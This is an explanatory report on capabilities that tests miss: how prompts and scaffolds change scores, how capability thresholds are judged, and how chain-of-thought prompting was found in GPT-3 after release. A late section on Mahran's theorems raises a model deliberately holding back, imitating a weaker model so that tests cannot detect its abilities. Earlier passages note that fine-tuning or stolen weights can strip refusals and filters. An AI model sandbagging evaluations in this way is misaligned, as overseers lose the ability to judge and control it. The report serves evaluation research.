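# Unelicited AI capabilities and recognizing only in hindsight that a level was crossed

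## Models, tests and capability levels

An unelicited capability is something an AI model could do but nobody has yet found a way to make it do. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to help decide how tightly to guard each model. But testers see only what a model does with the instructions, tools and time they give it. Someone else may later use better instructions, or better software around the same model, and get results the testers never saw. The standard example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), researchers discovered only several months after GPT-3's release that it did better on hard tasks when asked to write out its reasoning.

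Discoveries like this complicate any rule that depends on what a model can do. Several developers have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain level of ability. Suppose a model tests below that level in the spring and is found to be above it in the fall, though the model itself has not changed. People can then disagree in good faith about when it crossed the level and whether the spring result was a mistake.

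### From raw text to an assistant

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. In pre-training, the expensive first stage, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program then adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a p of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0.

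This procedure doesn't specify skills such as arithmetic, French or chemistry. A model picks them up because they help with the guessing, and the developer gets no list of them at the end. Developers can forecast a big model's average loss quite precisely from small models. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, using small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. But loss predicts particular skills poorly. As models grew, their results improved gradually on some of the 202 tasks in the BIG-Bench benchmark, jumped on others, and stayed flat or got worse on the rest. Bowman compared paying for a larger model to "buying a mystery box". That evidence is more than three years old, but developers still have to run tests to find out what their models can do.

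A model fresh from pre-training is called a base model. It only continues text, so it may respond to a request to list the causes of the First World War with another exam question. Two more kinds of training, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training program strengthens behavior that scores well. The scores can come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks them. In *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online reported that, according to an international panel of scientists, improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training.

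Several versions of a model exist during its development, and testers have to state which one they used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The choice of version matters because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

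Elicitation means getting a trained model to show an ability. The easiest way is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives. Changing the wording can help, and so can adding worked examples. Putting a few solved problems before the new one is called few-shot prompting. Bowman notes that GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples was apparently discovered only after the model had been trained.

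A scaffold is software that does more than prompt a model once. It feeds the model inputs, runs its actions, keeps its notes and calls it again. With only a prompt, a model repairing a large computer program has to write the whole repair in one go. A scaffold can show it one file at a time, run the program's tests on the attempted repair, paste the error messages into the next input and repeat this for hours. It can also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. None of this changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of material, does change them, so it is often hard to tell whether it brought out an ability the model already had or added a new one.

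Then there is the inference budget: the computing, or the number of tokens or attempts, that testers allow a model while it works on a task. Its effect can be large. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. To benefit from the higher pass@10, a user needs some way to spot the correct answer among the ten. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, and a person or a program picks the one that looks best.

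Researchers call a technique a post-training enhancement if it improves a system after the main training run and costs little compared with that run. Most of the methods above can qualify, but they are easy to leave out of an evaluation. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public record of changes to its safety policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N or asking the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it was unlikely to have missed much, and began to track such omissions systematically.

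Separate terms help distinguish what a model has done from what it could do. Demonstrated capability is what people have observed a model do under the elicitation they used. Latent capability is what the model could do under some specified elicitation, whether or not anyone has tried it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability measured in a test and the capability that better elicitation of the same model would reveal.

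### What a score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A model that completes 30 of 100 tasks scores 30, but the score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a full description of a test covers. This includes the exact version of the model, how the testers accessed it, its settings, the tools it had, its inference budget and the style of prompt. Changing any of these may change the score, even if the weights and tasks stay the same.

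Carro and colleagues also distinguish the criterion, the quality that testers care about, from the metric, the formula that turns it into a number. Testers who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the number measures the right thing. For example, a program may pass all its tests and still be one that no engineer would want to keep.

Testers interpret a score by comparing it with a baseline. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks, and it depends on their expertise, time and resources. A specialist with a full day and a library will do better than a student with an hour, so a model can score above one human baseline and below another on the same benchmark.

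Even a careful score with a good baseline comes from a test, and test conditions differ from real-world use. Computer Weekly, in *Second ever international AI safety report published*, quoted the international panel's warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The panel calls this gap between scores and the real world the "evaluation gap". It is easy to confuse with the elicitation gap, which is the difference between two results from the same model.

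### Levels that call for safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs using the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. For models at this level, the company plans to extend its existing protections to a wider set of uses. Those protections include automatic filters on dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users, and security controls.

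This threshold is described in words, with no fixed score attached. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone has to judge from the scores whether the model fits the description, and the scores may not be enough to decide. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

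A threat assessment is a dated statement about which dangerous abilities a model has or lacks. In its system card of September 1, 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. Based on this assessment, the company released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

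Developers sometimes cannot say whether a model has reached a capability level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. By September 1 it had run more evaluations, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, given "the right tools and access".

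"The model lacks this ability" is the hardest of these verdicts to support, because even a hundred failures may only show that the testers kept using the same poor prompt. A few clean successes are enough to show that a model can do something.

### Where the weights are

Weights are files, and it matters who has a copy. Many developers keep theirs on their own servers, and users send text in and get text back. The developer can then filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly tighten the rules. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the general public gets Fable, with filters on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organizations can get Mythos, with fewer filters. Anthropic did the same with their successors, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

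Other developers publish their weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, build any scaffold around it and fine-tune it, including to remove its tendency to refuse. Nobody has to report what they find, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Only the safeguards from training are certain to be included with published weights, and fine-tuning may undo them.

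More people try more things with a public model, so they probably discover its unelicited abilities sooner, but the developer can then do little about them.

Weights on a private server can also be stolen. For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. A thief can remove the filters and fine-tune the model, so a developer who tested only the product with its safeguards in place would have tested something weaker than what the thief has.

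### Model M

Suppose a developer tests a model, Model M, in March on a benchmark with a top score of 100. The developer's policy sets the capability threshold at 50. (Real thresholds are rarely this neat, as Anthropic's shows.) With a plain prompt and no scaffold, M scores 30. The developer writes a threat assessment, dated March, which states that M has not reached the threshold. The 20 points between the score and the threshold serve as a safety buffer in case the test missed some of M's ability.

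In September somebody writes a new scaffold for M. With the same weights, M now scores 60 on the same benchmark.

The elicitation gap in March was therefore at least 30 points, 10 more than the buffer allowed. It may have been larger, since someone could write a better scaffold in December. If the developer has kept the weights on its own servers, it can restrict access to M the same day. If it published them in March, everyone who downloaded M can get a score of 60 from it once they have the scaffold.

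M's weights have not changed since March, which is a strong reason to think it had the ability then. But its performance depends partly on the scaffold, and no such scaffold existed in March.

Whether M had reached the level in March depends on the policy, which can define the level by what a model could do or by what someone has seen it do. If only observed performance counts, M may have had the ability in March and still have been below the level.

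Whether the March assessment was wrong depends on what it claimed. The claim that M scores 30 with a plain prompt was true in March and still is. The claim that no one could get M to 50 was false if M had the ability all along. The developer wrote that M had not reached the level, and whether that was false depends on how its policy defines reaching a level.

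## How step-by-step reasoning was found in GPT-3 after its release

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. The largest version had 175 billion parameters. The team tested GPT-3's arithmetic with few-shot prompts, and the model had to write each answer right away.

GPT-3's scores fell quickly as the numbers got longer. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that, with examples in the prompt, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of problems that combined three one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). Without examples it did worse on all of these. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 reasonably proficient at arithmetic, which was fair for a program that had only learned to continue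 text. But a reader could easily have concluded that it couldn't reliably multiply two-digit numbers, which was true with prompts of that kind.

### AI Dungeon and the first users

AI Dungeon 2 is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020, one of its settings, Dragon, ran on GPT-3. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when users asked for the answer outright, as Brown and colleagues had found. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), credits the game's players and other early users of GPT-3 with discovering in July 2020 that they could get it to solve such problems by setting up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

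Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists some of the early posts. Anonymous players on the message board 4chan got step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 by talking to Holo the Wise Wolf, a fantasy character, and worked through arithmetic in a scenario based on the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. On July 17, a Twitter user called kleptid reported that GPT-3 could also check possible answers one after another, like a loop in a computer program.

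These posts don't measure how often this worked, because people post their successes and nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts. A player who replies after every line can also help solve the problem by steering the model away from a mistake. Still, the posts are good evidence that GPT-3 could sometimes solve the kinds of problems it usually failed, and that text alone was enough to get it to do so.

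Bowman, whose account opened this report, dates the discovery to several months after GPT-3's release. Gwern puts it at about two months after the paper. The difference matters little here, but it arises because the discovery is hard to pin to one date. Hobbyists knew the trick in July 2020, but researchers didn't publish careful scores for it until 2022.

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, the first academic paper to take the hobbyists seriously. They noted that users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's models had shared successful techniques mostly on blogs and social media. They cited experiments by kleptid and by Zachary Robertson, who had used a dialogue to guide GPT-3 through the steps of math problems. They also argued that OpenAI's tests had significantly underestimated what GPT-3 could do without examples in the prompt.

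Reynolds and McDonell had two smaller versions of GPT-3 translate French sentences into English and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. OpenAI had reported a score of 22.4 for the larger version without examples. Reynolds and McDonell got 33.3 from a prompt that contained only the names of the two languages, some colons and the French sentence. When they tested OpenAI's format themselves, it scored only 27.9 even with ten examples. Adding one example to the simple prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. OpenAI's best reported score for that size was still higher, at 38.3 with 64 examples, but the simple prompt showed how much a score could depend on punctuation.

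Reynolds and McDonell also suggested asking the model to solve a problem "by splitting it into steps". They didn't measure how well that worked.

### Scratchpads and worked examples

The idea of having a model write out its steps predates GPT-3. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trace it to researchers who trained a model from scratch in 2017 to explain its solutions to math word problems. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues had language models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". To predict what a short Python program would output, a model first wrote down the state of the calculation line by line. This worked better than predicting the output directly, and the scratchpad also let models add numbers of up to ten digits.

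But Nye's team got its best results by fine-tuning models to use the scratchpad. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that prompts with examples did worse. That left open how well prompting alone would work on ordinary word problems.

Wei and colleagues, at Google, first posted their paper in January 2022 (the figures here come from a later revision). They used ordinary few-shot prompting, in which each example is a question and its answer, and changed only the examples. They added a short written solution before each answer, which they call a chain of thought. In one of their illustrations, the question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After a standard example, the model answered 27. After an example with a written solution, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

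The team wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for most of its math benchmarks. One of those benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. GSM8K was hard for the models of the time. When OpenAI introduced it in 2021, the company's best system scored 55%, using a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a second model to check the answers. A small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%. MultiArith, an older and easier benchmark, also has multi-step problems.

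In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. They then fed the question and that reasoning back to the model with a second prompt for the final answer.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, Codex is an OpenAI model for writing code, and text-davinci-002 is a later version of GPT-3.

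| Model and kind of prompt | GSM8K, without steps | GSM8K, with steps | MultiArith, without steps | MultiArith, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, eight examples (Wei and colleagues) | 15.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| Codex, eight examples (Wei and colleagues) | 19.7 | 63.1 | 44.0 | 96.2 |
| PaLM, eight examples (Wei and colleagues) | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |
| text-davinci-002, no examples (Kojima and colleagues) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 17.7 | 78.7 |
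| PaLM, no examples (Kojima and colleagues) | 12.5 | 43.0 | 25.5 | 66.1 |

With eight examples and no fine-tuning, PaLM slightly beat the 55% scored by OpenAI's fine-tuned system. When Kojima and colleagues had PaLM write 40 separate solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, its score without examples rose from 43.0% to 70.1%. With the same weights, PaLM had scored 12.5% when given only the question.

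The gains were much smaller or absent on tasks that don't need several steps. On word problems that take a single operation, text-davinci-002 did slightly worse with worked examples (88.8%) than without (90.9%). Its score on a common-sense test fell from 79.5% to 73.5%.

The wording of the added sentence also affected accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, at 78.7%, and the phrase that Reynolds and McDonell had suggested got 72.2%. "Let's think" alone got 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8%, about the same as no added sentence, and "Abrakadabra!" got 15.5%. The baseline scores, without step-by-step reasoning, also depended on wording. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with one phrase asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another.

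Wei and colleagues had a similar experience with a task outside their main experiments, reversing a list of five items. Two of them tried their best but could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked. A third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without that third attempt, the team might have concluded that the model could not reverse a list.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A model like GPT-3 does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to answer a question immediately, it must fit the whole calculation into one pass. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", it can read the 3 when it produces the next token, and only the addition is left. The text serves as its working memory, and Gwern stresses that these models have no other place to keep an intermediate result from one token to the next.

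Gwern also guesses at why GPT-3 didn't reason step by step on its own. Pre-training had taught it to continue text the way people write, and people usually follow a question with an answer and seldom show their work. The examples in OpenAI's tests probably made this worse, since each was a problem followed immediately by its solution, and the model continued the pattern.

Some arithmetic, also from Gwern, gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose a problem takes five steps, each step goes right with probability p independently of the others, and a mistake in any step ruins the answer. Then

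chance of a correct answer = p⁵.

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step of a five-step problem right, its chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% per step, it is about 95%. So if writing out the steps makes each one easier and raises its reliability from 90% to 99%, wrong answers drop from 41% to 5%. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement with plain prompts might take a model more than ten times as large. The improvement is larger for longer problems, with accuracy on a ten-step problem rising from about 35% to 90%.

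The formula also suggests why weak models gain nothing from writing out their steps. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will get a five-step solution right only about 3% of the time.

This is a toy model. Real mistakes are not independent, and a language model can sometimes correct one. Extra steps can also do harm. Kojima and colleagues found cases in which text-davinci-002 reached the right answer, then took an unnecessary step and ended up with a wrong one.

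Not every way of breaking a problem down helps. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes an attempt to improve GPT-3's arithmetic with prompts that split each number into units, tens, hundreds and so on. GPT-3 did worse than in OpenAI's original tests. GPT-2, a much smaller model, did very well with the same method after fine-tuning.

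### Dots in place of reasoning

Wei and colleagues tested three other possible explanations for the gains. Most of these tests used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, because running GPT-3 and PaLM was expensive. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.5% with standard examples and 14.3% with a chain of thought.

The team tested three possible explanations for why worked solutions help LaMDA on GSM8K, and none of the test prompts beat standard examples. The first was that the model benefits from the extra computing it does while writing more tokens. When it wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation the problem required, it scored 6.4%. The second was that worked solutions help the model use relevant knowledge from pre-training, in which case they should help even if the reasoning comes after the answer. With that order it scored 6.1%. The third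 was that the model needs only the equation, not the sentences around it. Prompts that asked for an equation alone got 5.4%, though they did help on a benchmark with simpler problems.

An eight-point difference on a hard benchmark is weak evidence, but the same pattern was much stronger on another task. The prompt describes several people who each either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must determine whether the coin is still heads up. LaMDA got 49.0% with standard examples, which is about chance, and 99.6% with a chain of thought. It got 50.7% when dots replaced the reasoning and 50.2% when the reasoning came after the answer.

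So the content of the steps mattered, and it had to come before the answer. The dots experiment doesn't prove that models can't use filler tokens for hidden calculation, because LaMDA wasn't trained to do so.

### Only in large models

Wei and colleagues reported that a chain of thought helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical solutions and often scored lower than they did with standard examples. For example, a version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters dropped from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K.

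Their own tables show that the gains from chain-of-thought prompting clearly depended on model size but started well below 100 billion parameters. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K and from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. A LaMDA model with 68 billion parameters rose from 8.7% to 32.4% on MultiArith.

This made the technique easy to miss. Researchers often try ideas on small models first because they take less compute. Anyone who had done so here would have seen no benefit, or a slight loss, and would have had good reason to drop the idea. With standard prompts, scores on many of these tasks also stayed low as models grew, so larger models seemed to have gained little.

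### Did the original GPT-3 already have the ability?

The best-known scores come from text-davinci-002, so they don't by themselves support the common claim that GPT-3 could do math all along. OpenAI had tuned that model to follow instructions, using data from as late as June 2021, and had not published the details, which Kojima and colleagues list as a limitation. If the tuning data contained worked solutions, some of the ability that prompts brought out in 2022 may not have been in the 2020 model.

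They also tested the original model, which OpenAI still offered as davinci. They ran it and two tuned successors on MultiArith with four kinds of prompt.

| Model | Question only | Eight standard examples | "Let's think step by step" | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

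Given eight examples in both cases, the original GPT-3 solved more than five times as many MultiArith problems when the examples included the working, and the elicitation gap was at least 36 points. The later tuning can't explain this result or the posts of July 2020, which came before text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 existed.

But 44.3% is less than half of 93.0%. With identical prompts, the rest of the improvement came from whatever OpenAI had done to the model in between. The single sentence that made the technique famous took the original model only to 19.0%, so four in five answers were still wrong. That smaller gain is in one respect the better evidence. Someone could object that eight worked examples teach the model a method, whereas "Let's think step by step" contains no method to teach. (Whether a given technique draws out an ability or adds one is the subject of a later section.)

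The evidence for the original model is also thin. It consists of the hobbyists' posts and one benchmark, which Kojima and colleagues ran in spring 2022. They gave no GSM8K score for this model. These results suggest that in 2020 GPT-3 could already solve several times as many multi-step problems as it did with standard prompts, but still failed most of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what a model can do, and the table supports this even for the oldest model in it.

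### Chess in September 2023

In another case three years later, the result depended on the format of the prompt. The programmer Grant Slatton had tried OpenAI's chat models and reported that GPT models could not play chess. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continued text as GPT-3 had, without the chat format of ChatGPT. Slatton gave it games in standard chess notation and had it write the next move. Slatton reported that it played at around 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player.

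A likely reason is that the web contains many game records. A model trained to continue text would follow a prompt that looks like a game record with a sensible next move, but it may respond to a chat message about chess with something else.

This case is less clear-cut than GPT-3's because the successful test used a different model from the failed ones. The chat models may have played badly because of the format, their extra training, or both, so the whole difference should not be read as an elicitation gap in a single set of weights. Still, the claim that GPT models can't play chess had been reasonable, and one new model with the right kind of prompt was enough to refute it.

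### From prompt to training

Developers soon stopped relying on users to ask for the steps. Gwern writes that by 2023 it had become standard to train models on step-by-step solutions that other models had written. Models specially trained to reason were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt.

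A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, even if the prompt doesn't ask it to. Telling it to think step by step should therefore add little, and a tester who leaves out that instruction no longer misses most of the model's math ability. The particular gap that AI Dungeon players found in 2020 has largely closed.

The method is still changing. Most reasoning models work step by step, much as GPT-3 did in those early dialogues. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to go beyond step-by-step reasoning.

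## What it is to have a capability and not show it

Whether GPT-3 could already solve multi-step problems in May 2020, before anyone had seen it do so, depends on what "could" means. GPT-3 mostly failed such problems in OpenAI's tests, so "could" can't mean that it was solving them. It also has to mean more than that a right answer was possible, because a language model gives every token some probability and so has some chance of writing anything.

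For a model with fixed weights, a kind of task, and an elicitation E, let p(E) be the chance that the model succeeds at such a task under E. The model's performance is the share of tasks it got right in a particular test, which estimates p(E) for the E that the testers used. Its demonstrated capability is whatever such tests have found so far. Its latent capability under a given E is p(E) itself, which exists whether or not anyone has tried E, just as a loaded die has some chance of landing on six before anyone rolls it.

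Possibility requires only that p(E) be above zero. Propensity, by contrast, is how often the model does something in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to get it to.

### The random typist

Suppose a program ignores its input and picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call such a program UNIFORM. It could produce a proof of any theorem, but its chance of typing one particular proof of 1,000 tokens is 1 in 50,000^1,000, or about 1 in 10^4,699, so nobody would say that it can do mathematics.

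Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners hold that a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some conditions. This reliability requirement rules out UNIFORM, but a model can also be reliably right for the wrong reason. For example, if a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gets the sum right without adding.

A model can score well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. BERT, an early Google language model, did well at judging whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that reused enough of the premises' words, and it did worse on examples designed to make those shortcuts fail. GPT-4 had largely memorized a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score on them would have been weak evidence that it could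 reason about causes.

### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, borrowed from a long philosophical debate about human abilities. On their analysis, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across suitable questions when it "tries" to. It counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

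The quotation marks are theirs, and the analysis doesn't require a model to have intentions. An output counts as a try if treating it as one correctly predicts how it would change. They suggest checking that the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to say 57 fails because it still says 57 when 23 becomes 24. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may say 57 once, but rewording the question will probably change its answer.

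A try needn't succeed. A model that answers 58 however the question is worded, and 59 when 23 becomes 24, is adding badly.

To evaluate a model this way, testers ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that weren't attempts to answer, and check whether it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. If they have to discard nearly all the outputs, the result means little.

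The analysis helps explain what different kinds of elicitation do. A model trained to refuse harmful requests seldom tries to fulfill them, but when it does, it may succeed as often as it did before that training. Solved examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task. Harding and Sharadin think a chain of thought works differently, by making success more likely when the model is already trying. If so, GPT-3 was trying and failing at OpenAI's multiplication problems in 2020, which looks the same from the outside as lacking the ability.

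The two checks don't suit every task. In translation, almost any change to a sentence changes the correct output, so testers have almost nothing irrelevant to vary. A harder case is a model trained so effectively against writing hate speech that no prompt will ever get it to try. Most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that, for a model to be capable of X, some action leading to X must be practically available to it. For a text model, they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action.

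That again raises the question of how small a probability is too small. The analysis also gives no number for "reliably", and it sets no limit on how much time or money it may take to find or use the right conditions, so a prompt that takes ten years to find counts as much as one that takes an afternoon.

### Competence, performance and the missing piano

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. A tired speaker makes mistakes without forgetting any grammar. In the same way, someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries doesn't lose the skill when the light is bad.

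The cognitive scientist Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Image recognition systems and others sometimes fail in ways no person would, and Firestone asked when such failures reflect a real difference in capacity and when they are only superficial. Harding and Sharadin draw on this work to argue that giving every model an identical prompt isn't necessarily fair, because the same test conditions can hold one model back more than another. They would instead compare each model at its best.

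Philosophers also separate general from specific abilities. A pianist in a room without a piano has the general ability to play the piano but lacks the specific ability to play it there and then. Philosophers call an ability masked when something blocks it without removing it. For example, a person who can't break a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap still has the general ability to break vases. A perfect content filter would mask a model's ability to write malware. The model and its filter together couldn't write it, but the model would still have the general ability.

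The hypothetical Model M, whose score doubled in September with a new scaffold, is a harder case than the pianist because that scaffold didn't exist in March. In March, M was more like a harpsichord player in 1690, some years before the first piano. In a sense this player could play the piano, since they would have managed a tune if they had sat down at one, but nobody could have used that ability at the time.

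This is where competence is a misleading model for latent capability. Competence is supposed to be in the speaker's head and stay the same across situations. A latent capability is relative to an elicitation, so M had one score under a plain prompt and another under a scaffold that nobody had written. (How much of the second score belongs to the scaffold is a further question.)

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

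A model may almost never do something unasked that it does easily on request. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) had three leading models of early 2026 produce 300 stories and pieces of practical advice. None solved a problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or any other means without a real cause. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials.

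The study is small, and Shigemura judged all the outputs alone. Listing examples of miraculous endings is also easier than building a story around one. Still, the study shows that a low propensity is poor evidence of a missing capability. With no cases in 300 outputs, the rate in ordinary use could still be about 1%, but even a rate of zero would not have meant that the models couldn't do it.

Safety assessments need to measure both a model's propensities and what it does when someone tries hard to elicit a capability. Developers can use the first to predict what the model will do unprompted, and the second to predict what a determined user, or someone who has stolen the weights, could get it to do.

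### Why a failure proves less than a success

In 2020 Gwern summed up months of other people's failed prompts in the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". When someone reported that GPT-3 couldn't do a task, Gwern often found that it could with a better prompt or better settings. One successful elicitation shows that a model can do a task, but to show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every elicitation, including those nobody has thought of.

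A single success may be luck, especially if there are only a few possible answers, but testers can check by repeating the test as often as they like. Repeating a failed test can't rule out that the model would succeed with a prompt they haven't invented.

Better prompts would not remove the asymmetry entirely. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of it that concerns the evaluator's limits as well as the model's. In its example, a judge looks only at the final digit of a worked solution and ignores the reasoning. The judge sends a model a solution and accepts any reply with the same final digit, since the two look the same to the judge. A model that also follows the reasoning can give the same replies as one that reads only the digit, and both pass every time. A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 has to reply to both digits in the same way, so it fails on one of them.

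A model that can distinguish all the inputs its evaluator can distinguish can pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable answer. A model that confuses two inputs with no acceptable answer in common must fail on at least one of them. Passing a test therefore sets a minimum on what the model can distinguish, but no maximum. A model that can make all the distinctions a weaker model makes can also imitate it perfectly, and while it does so, no behavioral test can tell the two apart.

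The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The model's reply depends only on what it picks up from the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. (Any random seed counts as part of the input.)
- The evaluator tries every input in the range it wants to draw conclusions about.
- To infer from a failure that the model missed a distinction, the evaluator must also assume that the model is cooperative. It has to understand how the evaluator sees things and pass whenever it is able to.

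Mahran says that telling inputs apart is necessary for an ability but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a program that copies its input tells all inputs apart without understanding any of them. The theorems also count a model as able to give any pattern of replies that its perception allows, even if it has no way to compute them. This sense of "able" is uncomfortably close to UNIFORM's. So the theorems help little in finding out what an actual language model can do. They do establish that a safety argument based only on failed tests has to assume the model wasn't holding back.

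### When repeated failure does count

People regularly conclude that a model can't do something, and they are often right. Each failure adds to the evidence that the model lacks the capability, but how much it adds depends on how the failure came about.

If a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts under one elicitation, its success rate under that elicitation is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate of one in ten thousand at the same confidence takes about 30,000 failures. Neither bound applies directly to a different prompt.

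To learn about the ability more broadly, testers need methods that fail for different reasons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose testers initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that each method has a 50% chance of bringing the ability out if the model has it. After five independent methods fail, the chance that the model has the ability is 1 in 33, or about 3%. If the five methods are slight variations on one prompt, and always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 1 in 3.

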